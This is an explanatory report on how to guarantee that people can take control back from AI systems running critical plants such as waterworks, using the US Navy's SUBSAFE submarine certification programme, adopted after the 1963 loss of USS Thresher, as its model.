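# Guaranteed recovery paths when AI systems control critical operations

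## The loss of USS Thresher and the problem of recovery under AI control

USS Thresher, a nuclear-powered attack submarine of the United States Navy, sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep-diving test off Massachusetts, and all 129 people aboard died. Less than two months later the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies that submarines can keep the sea out and recover from flooding.

AI already controls equipment at some chemical and gas plants, and power grids, waterworks and hospitals could follow. Whoever is responsible for such an operation must be able to remove the AI from control and keep the operation safe without it. This report examines what it takes to guarantee that recovery. The Navy has had to answer a similar question about submarine flooding since 1963, and the report uses its answer as a model.

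The Thresher had just come out of shipyard maintenance and was on sea trials, with the rescue ship Skylark overhead to keep contact. According to *USS Thresher* (Houston, 2020), at 9:13 a.m., with the submarine at test depth, the deepest it was meant to go in normal service, Skylark's crew heard a garbled report of "minor difficulty" and an attempt to blow, or force compressed air into the ballast tanks to make the boat rise. A second message at 9:15 was unintelligible. At 9:17 they made out the words "test depth", then heard the sounds of an implosion. The wreck lies under 8,400 feet of water.

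Nobody knows exactly why the Thresher sank, and submariners still argue about it. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, acknowledged this uncertainty to Congress before describing what the Navy thinks happened. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints that were exposed to full sea pressure. During the last maintenance period, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, and only as far as testing would not delay the ship. Fourteen percent, or about 20 joints, were substandard. If the 145 were typical, the Thresher went to sea with more than 400 substandard joints, but Sullivan did not say how the yard had chosen which ones to test. The results still gave the yard a warning. According to Houston, however, people did not yet understand ultrasonic results well, and the rules did not require rework on a joint that failed ultrasound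 if it passed a visual inspection and a system test.

The Navy believes one or more joints gave way in the engine room. On this account, the Thresher's crew then lost several ways of responding to the leak, one after another. They could not reach the equipment that would have stopped the flooding. The boat had no system for quickly closing its sea connections remotely, and some emergency gear was under deck tiles that had to be unbolted. Salt spray shorted electrical components, which shut down the reactor and the propulsion that might have driven the boat upward.

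The only remaining way to surface was to empty the ballast tanks with compressed air. Air cools sharply as it expands, and the air in the Thresher's tanks was damp because no rule required the yard to dry it. The Navy thinks ice restricted the airflow where the piping narrowed, so the ballast tanks emptied too slowly to offset the weight of water pouring into the engine room. Nobody had tried a full blow from test depth on the Thresher, the first submarine of its class. The Navy discovered the icing after the sinking, by running the test on other submarines.

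The crew may also have lacked a procedure for using the steam left over after a reactor shutdown. In NavSource's *USS Thresher Lest We Forget*, a collection of submariners' memories, Dick Vopelak recalls a shipyard briefing that blamed this, among other things, and said the steam could have driven the boat for another three to five minutes. This is one man's memory of a briefing, but inspecting the pipes would not have revealed a missing procedure.

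According to the Navy's reconstruction, a bad joint started the accident, and it became fatal because everything meant to deal with a leak failed. SUBSAFE is meant to prevent both failures. Sullivan gave its purpose as "maximum reasonable assurance of watertight integrity and recovery capability". NAVSEA's *USS Thresher* (2023), from the command that runs the programme, says more plainly that hulls must stay watertight and boats must be able to recover from unexpected flooding. The programme covers only these two aims. Other offices handle fire, weapons and reactor safety, and Sullivan called mission success a side benefit.

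The first changes followed the same division. To keep water out, the Navy replaced brazed joints in seawater systems with welded ones. For recovery, it required blow systems that work at every depth, fitted hydraulic valves to shut the hull openings, and began checking that crews could reach emergency equipment within a set time. SUBSAFE, whose certification process is covered in the next section, promises "maximum reasonable assurance", which applies to known dangers and stated limits. A guarantee of recovery from AI failure can only be a promise of the same kind.

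### How AI enters critical operations

Industrial sites use operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. Most of it involves no AI. A conventional controller keeps a measured quantity, such as the level in a tank, near a target value called the setpoint. It compares the two and opens or closes a valve to reduce the difference. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, describes three levels at which AI can be added to this kind of control.

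At the lowest level, the AI proposes a setpoint and an operator decides whether to use it. Some waterworks already have such tools. KYTNWPC's *OM Centered AI Digital Support Tools*, an abstract from a water-industry conference, describes software that recommends chemical doses to staff on their phones and lets them reject any recommendation. At the next level, the AI enters the setpoints itself, while conventional controllers still operate the valves. At the highest level, the AI operates the valves and pumps directly.

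The AI's level of control determines what still works when it stops. If the AI only advised, the operator still controls the equipment. If it chose setpoints, the conventional controllers keep working toward the last ones it entered, which may be poor choices. If it operated the equipment directly, nothing will be operating it unless the designers provided a backup.

The AI in question is mostly predictive machine-learning models rather than large language models. Joint guidance from the American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, and international partners places predictive models in a plant's operational layers and language models in the business layers above. The agencies add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such sites.

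In one documented case of direct control, Yokogawa and JSR Corporation let an AI run a distillation column at JSR's chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. It ran the column for 840 hours without a break, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The system used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. It controlled two valves on the column, which separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with nearly the same boiling point. Operators had been setting these valves by hand because changes in the weather upset the column and conventional controllers had never been able to compensate.

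The companies gave the AI control in steps. It first learned on a simulated copy of the plant. Engineers then checked its choices against past records and live data, and operators typed its proposed valve settings into the control system, so the AI was working at the advising level. It took control of the valves only after that. The plant kept its existing interlocks, which block an action unless set conditions hold, and its emergency shut-off devices. The companies also planned how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned.

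ENEOS, an energy group, bought the business in April 2022. In March 2023 the new company, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the AI after a field test of almost a year. The two announcements describe the same column. Yokogawa (2023) reported no problems over the year and 40% less steam use than under manual control, and called this the world's first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. The claim to be first is the vendor's own, though it is based on a search by an outside research firm.

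In an interview for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff said that at Yokkaichi they can "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation" (DCS is the plant's conventional distributed control system). For these two valves, however, normal operation meant adjusting them by hand, and according to the same interview a human cannot operate both at once. The fallback therefore depends on a manual skill that operators no longer need from day to day. During the 35 days, several operators telephoned to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI, because it was doing things with the valves that had never occurred to them. Such a call takes minutes, and the operators who called were evidently unsure that the decision was theirs.

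Yokogawa has since taken the method to a larger site, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents were directly controlling acid gas removal there, again tied into the existing plant's safety functions. Early results included 10% to 15% less use of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gas) and a marked fall in manual intervention by operators. The vendor rightly counts that fall as a benefit, but it also gives operators less practice at controlling the process by hand.

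It is hard to say how common direct AI control has become, because most surveys count all industrial uses of AI together. In a Cisco survey of more than 1,000 decision-makers, 61% of organisations ran AI in live operations and 20% considered their use of it mature (RCR Wireless, 2026). But the examples in Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026) include cameras that check product quality and vehicles that carry goods around a factory. Deloitte's *AI in Manufacturing* uses a narrower category, "physical AI / closed-loop systems", which 18% of participants reported, against 42% for machine learning in general. In a closed loop, the AI's output acts on the equipment with no person in between. The category seems to include robots as well, so 18% is probably an upper limit. Parsec, a software vendor that surveyed 1,200 manufacturing professionals, also found little AI in real-time operational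 control. Data centre operators surveyed by Uptime Institute (2026) trusted AI far more with analysing sensor data and predicting maintenance than with autonomous control.

Pune Prahar's *India emerges as one of the most advanced markets for autonomous energy* (2026) reports a conflicting figure from a Schneider Electric survey, in which 31% of energy organisations worldwide said they operate at "Full Autonomy". The companies rated themselves, and one with good conventional automation could have given itself a high rating, so the figure is weak evidence against the others. AI probably controls equipment directly at fewer than one in five industrial sites. The share must be smaller still in water, because WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), which had 100 respondents, found that 2% of utilities used AI at scale for any purpose.

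Many companies could not supply the number for their own sites. In a 2026 survey that the security firm Nozomi Networks co-sponsored, only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation. Without such a map, a company does not know where it needs a recovery path.

### Recovery and reliability

From here on, this report uses an invented waterworks as its example. It draws water from a river, filters it, doses it with chlorine to kill germs and pumps it up to a covered reservoir above a town of 80,000 people. The reservoir holds about ten hours' supply. An AI sets the pump speeds and the chlorine dose directly, minute by minute, from readings of flow, reservoir level and water quality. It replaced conventional controllers two years ago, and they are still in their cabinets. Two operators staff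 the control room by day and one by night.

The AI could do harm by adding too little chlorine, which lets disease through, or too much, which makes the water unfit to drink. It could also burst a main by running the pumps too hard. If it runs them too slowly, the reservoir drains, the pipes lose pressure and dirty water can seep in from the surrounding ground.

The waterworks' AI might freeze, produce wrong settings that look plausible, fall under an intruder's control, or pursue an unintended result. The recovery path is everything needed to get from such a failure to a safe state, a condition in which the operation can remain without causing serious harm. It consists of failure detection, the switchover, the fallback and the people. The fallback is the simpler or non-AI means of running the operation, or safely stopping it, once the AI is no longer in control. At the waterworks, it might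 be the old controllers, or operators working pumps by hand. Takeover is the transfer of control from the AI to human operators. A path that switches automatically to the old controllers may need no takeover at first, though somebody will eventually have to look after the plant.

None of these terms refers to how good the AI is. Reliability concerns how seldom the AI fails, and recoverability concerns what happens after it has. The two combine in a simple product:

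rate of harm = rate of AI failures × probability that recovery fails, given that the AI has failed

If the AI at the waterworks fails once a year and recovery goes wrong one time in a hundred, the town can expect one harmful event a century. Suppose the vendor then improves the AI until it fails only once in ten years. The operators get a tenth of the practice, the old controllers sit unused, and recovery goes wrong one time in ten. The town can still expect one harmful event a century, despite having a much better AI. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

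A good operating record is also weaker evidence than it looks. A staff member at Yokkaichi put the AI's reliability at "100%". If failures occur at random and at a steady rate, a year without one rules out only rates above about three a year, at 95% confidence. Showing by experience alone that failures happen less than once a decade would take about thirty years without a failure or any change to the AI or the plant. But staff can test a recovery path as often as they like, without waiting for the AI to fail.

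### Four conditions for a guarantee

Recovery is guaranteed only if four conditions hold: there is somewhere safe to go, the operation can get there in time, the fallback survives whatever disabled the AI, and current evidence shows that the fallback works. The Thresher met the first condition because it had a safe place to go, the surface.

A safe state is harder to find for other operations. A distillation column can usually shut down, but the waterworks can't stop because homes, a hospital and the fire hydrants all draw on the reservoir. With the pumps off, the town is fine for some hours but in trouble by the end of the day, so the safe state has to include some way of producing water. It may be a degraded mode, meaning continued operation at lower output or quality.

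Recovery also has to happen in time. Only four minutes passed between the Thresher's first report of difficulty and its last message, so a valve under bolted deck tiles was effectively unavailable. The time for recovery starts running out when the fault begins, even if no one has noticed it. If the AI at the waterworks starts underdosing chlorine at two in the morning and the night operator notices at five, three hours of badly treated water are already on their way to the reservoir, however quickly the operator then acts.

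The fallback must also survive whatever caused the AI to fail. On the Navy's account, the seawater that made it urgent to surface also shut down the reactor, removing one of the means of surfacing. This is why the formula above uses the probability that recovery fails *given* that the AI has failed. At the waterworks, the AI and the old controllers may read the same chlorine sensor. If that sensor drifts and the AI doses wrongly as a result, switching to the old controllers won't help, even though they would pass any test that staff ran while the sensor was accurate.

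The Thresher's crew had a blow system that no one had tested at full force from the depth where they would need it most. Industry is not obviously better prepared. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 696 industrial security practitioners by the SANS Institute, a security training body. Only 15% said that their critical processes could maintain safe production by hand, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Another 34% thought they were partly capable, and 40% did not know. The survey was about cyberattacks, not AI failure, but a waterworks that lost both its AI and its old controllers would depend on the same people and hand-operated valves. In *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026), the survey's author, Jason Christopher, says that rehearsal decides the outcome after an alarm, beginning with "who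 runs the plant by hand", and that most of the industry has yet to settle the matter. SANS separately asked a smaller group of security chiefs, who all expected their plants to keep running through a full compromise of their office networks. Plant managers and frontline operators, who would have to do the work, must take part in 58% of those chiefs' exercises.

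## How SUBSAFE certifies that a submarine can recover

Under SUBSAFE, the Navy lists the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out or help the boat recover from flooding. It does not allow the submarine to operate without restrictions until it has records showing that those parts meet its requirements. The Navy issued the first certification rules on 20 December 1963, eight months after the Thresher sank. Sullivan counted 37 changes to them over the next eleven years. In 1974, the Navy gathered everything into a requirements manual. NAVSEA's *SUPSHIP Operations Manual* (2019), a handbook for the officials who supervise private shipyards, still names that manual as the governing document.

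### The certification boundary

The strict rules apply only to a listed set of structures, systems and components, which the Navy calls the certification boundary. A part is on the list if the boat needs it to stay watertight or to recover. NASA (2002), whose safety staff studied the programme for ideas to use in human space flight, lists the pressure hull and its supporting structure, the systems that contain or touch seawater, and the systems a crew needs to recover from flooding. The boundary therefore includes the emergency blow piping, the steering and diving controls, and the trash disposal unit, which ejects rubbish through an opening in the hull.

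The manual defines the boundary in general terms. Boundary books for each class of submarine use diagrams to show which parts lie inside it, so someone planning a repair can look up a particular valve. The Navy keeps these books current while the submarines are in service. It has also redrawn the boundary over the years, which Sullivan attributed to better recovery equipment and tighter control of materials.

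Strict rules take time and money to follow. The safety engineer Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that people find SUBSAFE's rules acceptable and practical partly because they cover only what a submarine needs to surface and return to port.

At the waterworks, a boundary might contain the switch that cuts off the AI, the old controllers with their sensors and power supply, the alarms, and the valves that operators can turn by hand. These are perhaps a few dozen items in a plant with thousands. The AI could stay outside the boundary as long as nothing it does can stop the items inside from working. Anything the AI shares with the old controllers, such as the chlorine sensor, would have to be inside.

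The boundary consists of equipment, but a recovery path also needs people. SUBSAFE's manual sets rules for how crews operate equipment in an emergency, but NASA describes the tests of the crew's ability as running in parallel with SUBSAFE certification, under other arrangements. A waterworks that copied only the boundary books would certify its switch and valves without checking whether the night operator could use them.

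### Objective quality evidence

The Navy certifies a submarine's design, material, fabrication and testing. To certify the design, engineers check specifications and drawings against SUBSAFE's requirements. Shipbuilders have little freedom over the design because the Navy usually prescribes the method as well as the result. It believes the specifications contain lessons from many generations of submarines, which would be lost if contractors chose their own methods.

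Control of material begins with the purchase contract and continues through inspection on arrival, marking and storage until installation. Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, which overhauls submarines, analyses critical metals when they arrive, and workers can check a part's markings against a database before they fit it. Each welder must train and qualify in the specific procedure the job requires. Torque wrenches, pressure gauges and other measuring tools need regular calibration to keep their readings reliable. Testing starts with single components and ends with the whole boat at sea. For some components, the yard tests representative samples to destruction.

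All this work must produce objective quality evidence. SUBSAFE uses this term for any statement of fact about quality that is based on observations, measurements or tests and that someone else can verify. Examples are a weld record, an ultrasound result, a completed test form, or a document approving an exception. The worker signs to certify that the job met the requirements. An independent reviewer then examines the record, and the Navy keeps it for the life of the submarine.

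Sullivan told Congress that where this evidence is missing, "there is no basis for certification", no matter how skilled the workers or how good the result. Even a perfect weld cannot be certified without a record, because a person who was not there cannot tell it from a bad one. According to Leveson, the investigators of the Thresher's loss found that records of the work done on the boat and the critical materials used were incomplete or missing.

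Much of what people say about AI systems would not meet this definition, including the remark from Yokkaichi that the AI's reliability was "100%". A dated log of every time operators switched the AI off and kept the column stable by hand would meet it, as long as someone else could check the log against the plant's own data.

The evidence proves, according to Sullivan, that people took deliberate steps to comply with the requirements, but it can't prove that the requirements were right. Sullivan reports that the Thresher investigations found deficient specifications as well as deficient shipbuilding practices. A boat built to a deficient specification can be unsafe even if the records of the work are truthful. The Navy has to find flaws in the requirements by other means, such as testing equipment under the conditions in which crews would need it, and then change the requirements.

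The evidence also depends on the honesty of the people who sign it. NASA found that Portsmouth did not punish honest mistakes but could discipline a worker for failing to report one. The yard held about 140 formal inquiries a year into problems with non-nuclear work, most of them within a day or two of the event. Its union agreement barred it from using the results to discipline anyone. A fitter who expects punishment for a bad weld has a reason to record it as good, and this arrangement removes most of that reason.

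### Why the Navy does not certify on probabilities

SUBSAFE does not base certification on probabilistic risk assessments. Such an assessment lists the chains of failures that could lead to an accident, estimates how likely each failure is, and combines the estimates into an overall probability. Leveson says SUBSAFE doesn't rely on these assessments because they usually can't be verified.

The waterworks shows the difficulty. Suppose its managers claim that recovery fails no more than one time in a hundred. To support this by trials alone, at 95% confidence, they would need about 300 recoveries in a row without a failure:

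0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A recovery path that fails one time in a hundred would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, and few plants will ever run that many. An analyst could instead calculate a one-in-a-hundred failure rate from two backups, the old controllers and operators working by hand, if each fails one time in ten. But that calculation is valid only if the two failures are independent, which no inspector can confirm by looking at the equipment.

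Submarine designers use probabilities, but NASA found no significant use of full probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers at Electric Boat, one of the two yards that build American submarines, predicted hardware failure rates and human error rates, and they placed hazards on a five-by-five grid of likelihood against consequence. Such estimates can help a designer decide where to add a second valve, but the Navy will still want that valve's test record.

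SUBSAFE certifies submarines from records, without estimating risk, so the Navy can't say how likely a certified submarine is to recover from a flood of a given size. Nor can it say whether another million dollars would reduce the risk more if spent on welds or on valves. A plant owner whose regulator sets a numerical limit on risk would need estimates as well as records.

This is also why SUBSAFE promises "maximum reasonable assurance" without attaching a figure. Under the procedure, the phrase means that the boat met the requirements when the Navy accepted it, that it still meets them, and that the records support both statements for dives down to the authorised test depth. It does not mean that the crew would survive a flood larger than the designers planned for, or a danger that the manual does not yet cover.

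A certified submarine can still have known faults. The Navy rarely waives a top-level requirement for a new submarine, and then only if both the technical authority and the safety office agree. For boats in service, it accepts some departures from specification after engineers have analysed them. It may limit a boat's depth or speed until the yard repairs the fault.

Several small exceptions might each be harmless but dangerous together, so engineers review all temporary exceptions as a group before sea trials and other major events. NAVSEA leaves permanent exceptions out of this review because engineers have already accepted them for the life of the ship. This reasoning is not entirely convincing, because a permanent exception can combine with a new fault just as a temporary one can.

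### Keeping a submarine certified

A new submarine takes about five years to build and receives its first certification near the end. Auditors examine the boat in the final months. The crew then carries out a "fast cruise", in which they stay at the pier without outside contact and operate the submarine as they would at sea. Sea trials follow, moving in small steps through the range of conditions the design allows. Many of the designers and senior managers go along. The Navy reviews the evidence a second time before it authorises unrestricted operations.

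Any later repair could undo all this. The Navy manages such work through re-entry control, which applies to any job that actually or potentially changes the approved configuration of a part inside the boundary. The word "potentially" means that a worker can't skip the procedure because a job will probably change nothing.

Suppose a fitter has to replace the seal in a valve that closes an opening in the hull. An authorized person first approves the job, and a planner writes instructions that identify the work and the standard it must meet. The fitter follows them and signs for the work. A person independent of the job then checks that the paperwork is complete. The yard tests the valve, and a reviewer checks the test records for accuracy and completeness. Finally, someone confirms that every certification connected with the job is correct, and only then may the yard close the re-entry. Until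 then, the Navy does not treat the valve as restored to its certified condition, even if it works.

The signatures make particular people answerable for the job and create a record for anyone who later needs to know why a valve differs from the drawing. The yard starts using re-entry control well before the submarine is finished, from the first inspection before a component is tested, so a late change during construction is handled the same way as a repair ten years later.

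Re-entry control covers work done on a submarine, but not corrosion and wear, which SUBSAFE underestimated in its first years. In 1969 the Navy had the submarine USS Queenfish tested and inspected while considering a request to operate it for one more year before its overhaul. Lloyd (2006), in *SUBSAFE*, a NASA safety briefing, calls the results "surprisingly poor" and says they showed that the programme's controls were not robust enough. The briefing does not specify which parts had deteriorated. Still, the episode exposed a limit of certifying by records of past work, which describe a part's condition only at the time the work was signed off.

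The Navy's remedy was a programme of periodic inspections called Unrestricted Operation/Maintenance Requirement Cards. The programme began as a way to give one submarine an extra year and became a condition of unrestricted operation to test depth for the whole fleet. Each card states when, where and how to carry out an inspection or test, how much of the equipment to cover, what result is acceptable, when to repeat the check, and how to record and report the data. Setting the acceptable result in advance gives a tired crew or a hurried yard less room to accept a poor reading.

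Shipyards, smaller repair facilities and crews share the inspections, some of which can be done only in a yard. NAVSEA tracks all of them. If a submarine does not meet the requirements on its cards, the Navy can forbid it to submerge unless NAVSEA approves a waiver. This gives the people who want to use the boat a strong reason to get overdue inspections done. The equivalent at the waterworks would be to bar the AI from control until someone had carried out the overdue test of the fallback.

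### The audits

Auditors check whether the evidence and procedures meet requirements. A certification audit covers one submarine, at the end of construction or after a major maintenance period. A team from headquarters spot-checks a broad sample of the work and inspects some of the installed equipment.

It also picks at least three critical components for what the Navy calls a vertical audit, which examines the records behind each part. Auditors ask who installed the part, who inspected the work, and where those people's training records are. They ask who carried out the test, who witnessed it, and what qualified them to do so. They also ask where the metal came from and how samples from the same batch performed in fracture tests. A yard that had a summary but no supporting records would have trouble answering these questions.

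Headquarters audits the submarine itself only after maintenance periods of more than six months. For shorter periods, the yard's own quality staff and the fleet command audit the work. At its next audit of the yard, headquarters checks how well this arrangement works.

A functional audit examines an organisation's policies, procedures and practices, and some of its work in progress. The Navy audits shipyards, engineering offices, the fleet and NAVSEA's own headquarters. According to Leveson, it audited only individual ships until 1986, when it concluded that it had become complacent, and it now audits every level of the programme every two years. Staff from the shipyards and other field organisations examine headquarters, which must correct its faults as the other organisations must.

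A typical audit team has 20 to 30 members. About 80% are peers from other facilities that do SUBSAFE work, and the rest come from headquarters. They assume that the facility complies and set out to confirm it. Each finding must cite a clear violation of a requirement or be labelled an "operational improvement". The facility is expected to help make the report accurate, and the auditors take good ideas back to their own workplaces. Leveson counts this approach among the reasons for the programme's success.

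Auditors might go easy on colleagues who could audit them next year, and people with the same training might overlook the same things. The vertical audits offer some protection against leniency, since whether a test record exists doesn't depend on who is auditing. They offer less protection against shared blind spots, because auditors who must tie each violation to an existing requirement are less likely to notice that a requirement is missing. If they do notice, they can still report it as an "operational improvement."

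### Three offices that can stop a certification

Evidence is of limited use if the official who judges it also has to deliver the submarine on time. The Navy therefore divides responsibility among three offices, an arrangement informally called the "three-legged stool".

| Office | What it does | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Manages cost, schedule and performance, and must ensure that the boat complies with SUBSAFE | Can choose only among designs that the technical authority finds acceptable |
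| Technical authority | Sets the technical requirements and decides on departures from them | Must discuss its decisions with the other two offices, and the safety office can challenge its compliance |
| Safety office | Runs SUBSAFE and audits everyone who does SUBSAFE work | Does not have the final say on technical requirements |

A programme manager who is behind schedule can therefore pick the quickest approved option but can't approve a quicker one. The technical authority delegates some decisions, and shipyards may settle minor departures themselves within written limits.

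When a submarine is ready for certification, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official, with the other two offices present and in agreement. Any of the three offices can halt the process until the problem it has raised is resolved. The official must also discuss any dissenting opinions before approving.

In late 2002, the safety office and the managers of new submarine programmes had the same boss. The managers reported to the Program Executive Officer for Submarines and the safety office to NAVSEA's Deputy Commander for Submarines, but Rear Admiral Phil Davis held both posts. He oversaw both the managers who had to deliver new boats and the office that could block them, and he was also responsible for certifying those boats. NASA describes the safety office's route to the top of the Navy as independent, and on the organisation chart it was. The technical authority,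 by then under Sullivan, was more clearly separate.

Leveson says that the structure depends on support from top management, and that when programme managers complain that SUBSAFE will prevent them from meeting their goals, SUBSAFE prevails. NASA found the safety office relatively immune to budget pressure and gave the reason as "no certification, no submarine". The office is hard to ignore because it can withhold something its organisation badly wants.

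### Certifying software that steers the submarine

SUBSAFE was developed around pipes, valves and welds. The Navy set up a further certification programme when it introduced "fly-by-wire" control, in which the crew give commands to a computer that moves the rudder and the diving planes, the fins that tilt the boat up or down. Faulty software could drive a submarine too deep even without a leak, or keep the planes from lifting a boat that had begun to flood.

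The Seawolf class, designed near the end of the Cold War, makes limited use of fly-by-wire. Its successor, the Virginia class, was the first to rely primarily on it. While the Virginia was in development, NAVSEA formed a team to work out how to certify the software, and surveyed the aviation industry, which had more experience with fly-by-wire. The team examined every point where software interacted with systems inside the SUBSAFE boundary and wrote ten rules about the control of critical functions such as flood control, manoeuvring and the emergency blow. NASA reports one overarching rule, that software must not be able to take control of the submarine away from the crew.

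The resulting programme has its own requirements manual and applies only to the Seawolf and Virginia classes. It covers the software and the electronics that run it, from the first design through every later change. NAVSEA gives the programme's standard as maximum reasonable assurance that the ship control system will not cause an accident and will not prevent recovery from flooding or from a jammed control surface. The requirement not to prevent recovery would also suit the AI at the waterworks, which must never be able to block the switch to the old controllers, however well it doses chlorine.

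Public documents describe how the Navy and its contractors check the software in more detail than they describe the rules it has to satisfy. At Electric Boat, engineers analysed the software's requirements and design for hazards, repeated the analysis for each change, and held peer reviews that included safety staff. Navy laboratories separately checked the critical software for the Virginia, but they worked inside the team responsible for the ship control system and did not report to a higher level of management, so their check was less independent than SUBSAFE's audits.

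On the Seawolf, the crew can also disconnect the computers and steer with a traditional system that runs entirely on hydraulics. This protection does not depend on the software being written correctly.

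## What SUBSAFE's record shows and whether the method transfers to AI

Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which had no SUBSAFE certification and sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had never lost a certified submarine. Norfolk Naval Shipyard repeated the claim for the Thresher anniversary in April 2026, in a notice carried by DVIDS (2026), the military's media service. In September 2026, USS South Dakota reportedly touched the bottom (The Maritime Executive, *U.S. Navy Removes Command Triad From Attack Sub After a Reported Grounding*, 2026). The Navy did not lose the boat. It removed the commander but has not confirmed a grounding.

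People outside the Navy study SUBSAFE in large part because of this record. Copying the programme should give plants run by AI a dependable way to recover if the programme caused the record and if those plants resemble submarines in the ways that matter, but neither condition is obviously true.

### The losses before and after 1963

The 16 early losses had varied causes. Lloyd lists the boats, and Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, describes how each one sank. Seven collided with other vessels, one ran aground, one caught fire, and two sank for unknown reasons. The other five come closest to what SUBSAFE guards against. Four of them took in water through a corroded hull, an air intake or (probably) a broken pipe, and the fifth sank on a deep test dive. One of the collisions arguably doesn't belong on the list, because the Navy had already transferred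 that boat, R-19, to Britain when a Canadian ship mistook it for a German submarine and rammed it.

The count since 1963 also depends on definitions. USS Guitarro flooded and sank at a shipyard pier in May 1969, but it was still under construction and the Navy raised it. The same year, USS Chopper lost electrical power and plunged until its bow reached 1,011 feet, though its test depth was 400 feet. The crew brought it home, but the dive had strained the hull too badly for further service. A fire in 1988 put USS Bonefish permanently out of service, and one in 2012 did the same to USS Miami. The count excludes these four boats because none of them sank at sea.

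The loss of the Scorpion is harder to discount. The court of inquiry could not determine the cause, though it listed a torpedo accident first among the possibilities. According to Cox, analysts who later studied photographs of the wreck reached no definite answer either. Sullivan, however, said the evidence pointed to causes SUBSAFE would not have addressed.

The Scorpion was uncertified because the Navy had put off its SUBSAFE inspections and had not fitted the new emergency blow system. Leveson writes that the Chief of Naval Operations, under Cold War pressure to keep submarines at sea, had allowed it a shortened overhaul. The claim that no certified submarine has sunk therefore leaves out one that the Navy chose to operate without certification. A waterworks could produce a similarly clean record by running its AI while the fallback was uncertified and leaving those months out of the count.

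### How much the numbers prove

One way to test the record is to ask how many submarines the Navy would have lost since 1963 if nothing had changed. The years from 1946 to 1963 make a fairer baseline than the whole period, because they exclude the earliest boats and the Second World War. The Navy lost three submarines in those 18 years. At that rate, it would have lost about ten more in the 63 years since:

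3/18 × 63 = 10.5

If losses happen independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. With 10.5 losses expected, the chance of having none is e⁻¹⁰·⁵, or about 1 in 36,000.

That figure makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. It treats the old rate as if it were known exactly, when it comes from three events. A more careful calculation starts from the assumption that the risk never changed, so that each loss was equally likely to fall in any of the 81 years from 1946 to 2026. The chance that all three would fall in the first 18 years is then

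(18/81)³ ≈ 0.011

or about 1%. If the Scorpion counts as a fourth loss, the chance that at least three of the four would fall in those years is about 4%. The baseline is also slightly unfair to the older Navy. It ends with the Thresher, whose loss prompted the programme, so it was bound to contain at least one sinking.

So something probably did change. But only one of the three losses in the baseline, the Thresher, is directly relevant. USS Cochino burned after a battery explosion and USS Stickleback sank after a collision, and SUBSAFE was not designed to prevent either. The Thresher was also the only nuclear submarine the Navy had lost in its roughly eight years of operating them. The table repeats the calculation for these narrower groups, leaving out the Scorpion.

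| Losses counted | Before SUBSAFE | Expected since, at the same rate | Chance that all would fall before SUBSAFE if the risk never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-combat losses | 3 in 18 years | 10.5 | 1% |
| Flooding and failure to surface | 1 in 18 years | 3.5 | 22% |
| Nuclear submarines only | 1 in about 8 years | 7.9 | 11% |

Comparisons that more closely match what SUBSAFE does provide weaker evidence. A single loss is too little data to estimate the underlying rate precisely. For nuclear submarines, a 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 44 expected losses over the following 63 years, and at the low end, having no losses would be unsurprising.

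These calculations also treat all years alike, although the Navy had few nuclear submarines in the late 1950s and many more by the 1980s. Counting boat-years would make the early loss of the Thresher look more unusual and the later record look better. For the whole fleet, the adjustment would have the opposite effect, because the Navy has far fewer submarines now than it did at the height of the Cold War.

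Submarines also became safer for reasons unrelated to certification. Two of the boats that flooded before World War II, S-5 and Squalus, took in water through the system that supplied air to their engines, and a reactor needs no air. Older submarines also spent much of their time on the surface, where ships could hit them. The Navy as a whole became safer too. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 075* describes the Navy's accident record since about 1990 as extraordinarily good by historical standards, and says that accidents as bad as the destroyer collisions of 2017 happened almost every year before then.

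A second safety programme covers the same boats. Naval Reactors, which has been responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion since 1948, sets its own strict requirements, and its operators train for more than a year before they qualify. By the time of a NASA study (2003), it had accumulated more than 5,400 reactor-years of operation. Naval Reactors may explain some of the change after 1963, but not all of it, because it was already responsible for the Thresher's reactor.

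Cox's list includes at least six Soviet and Russian submarines that sank in service after 1968, among them the Kursk in 2000. This rough comparison shows that modern technology was not enough by itself to prevent sinkings. But five of the six sank after fires, explosions or a collision, and only one sank on a test dive. Much of the difference between these losses and the U.S. Navy's record must therefore come from things outside SUBSAFE, such as fire prevention, weapons handling and seamanship.

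SUBSAFE has very likely prevented some losses, because the welded pipe joints and the new blow systems could each save a boat. The loss figures can't show how many boats the programme saved, or how much of that was due to new hardware rather than certification.

### A submarine that recovered

An actual recovery is better evidence about recovery equipment than decades without an accident. On 8 January 2005, USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain about 360 miles southeast of Guam while travelling at full speed at a depth of 525 feet. According to the U.S. Navy, the collision wrecked the bow and caused 97 injuries and one death, and damage to the forward ballast tanks slowed the boat's ascent. The San Francisco still reached the surface and returned to port under its own power. Leveson reports that the pressure hull held, that the emergency blow system worked as intended, and that people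 in SUBSAFE regard the accident as a success.

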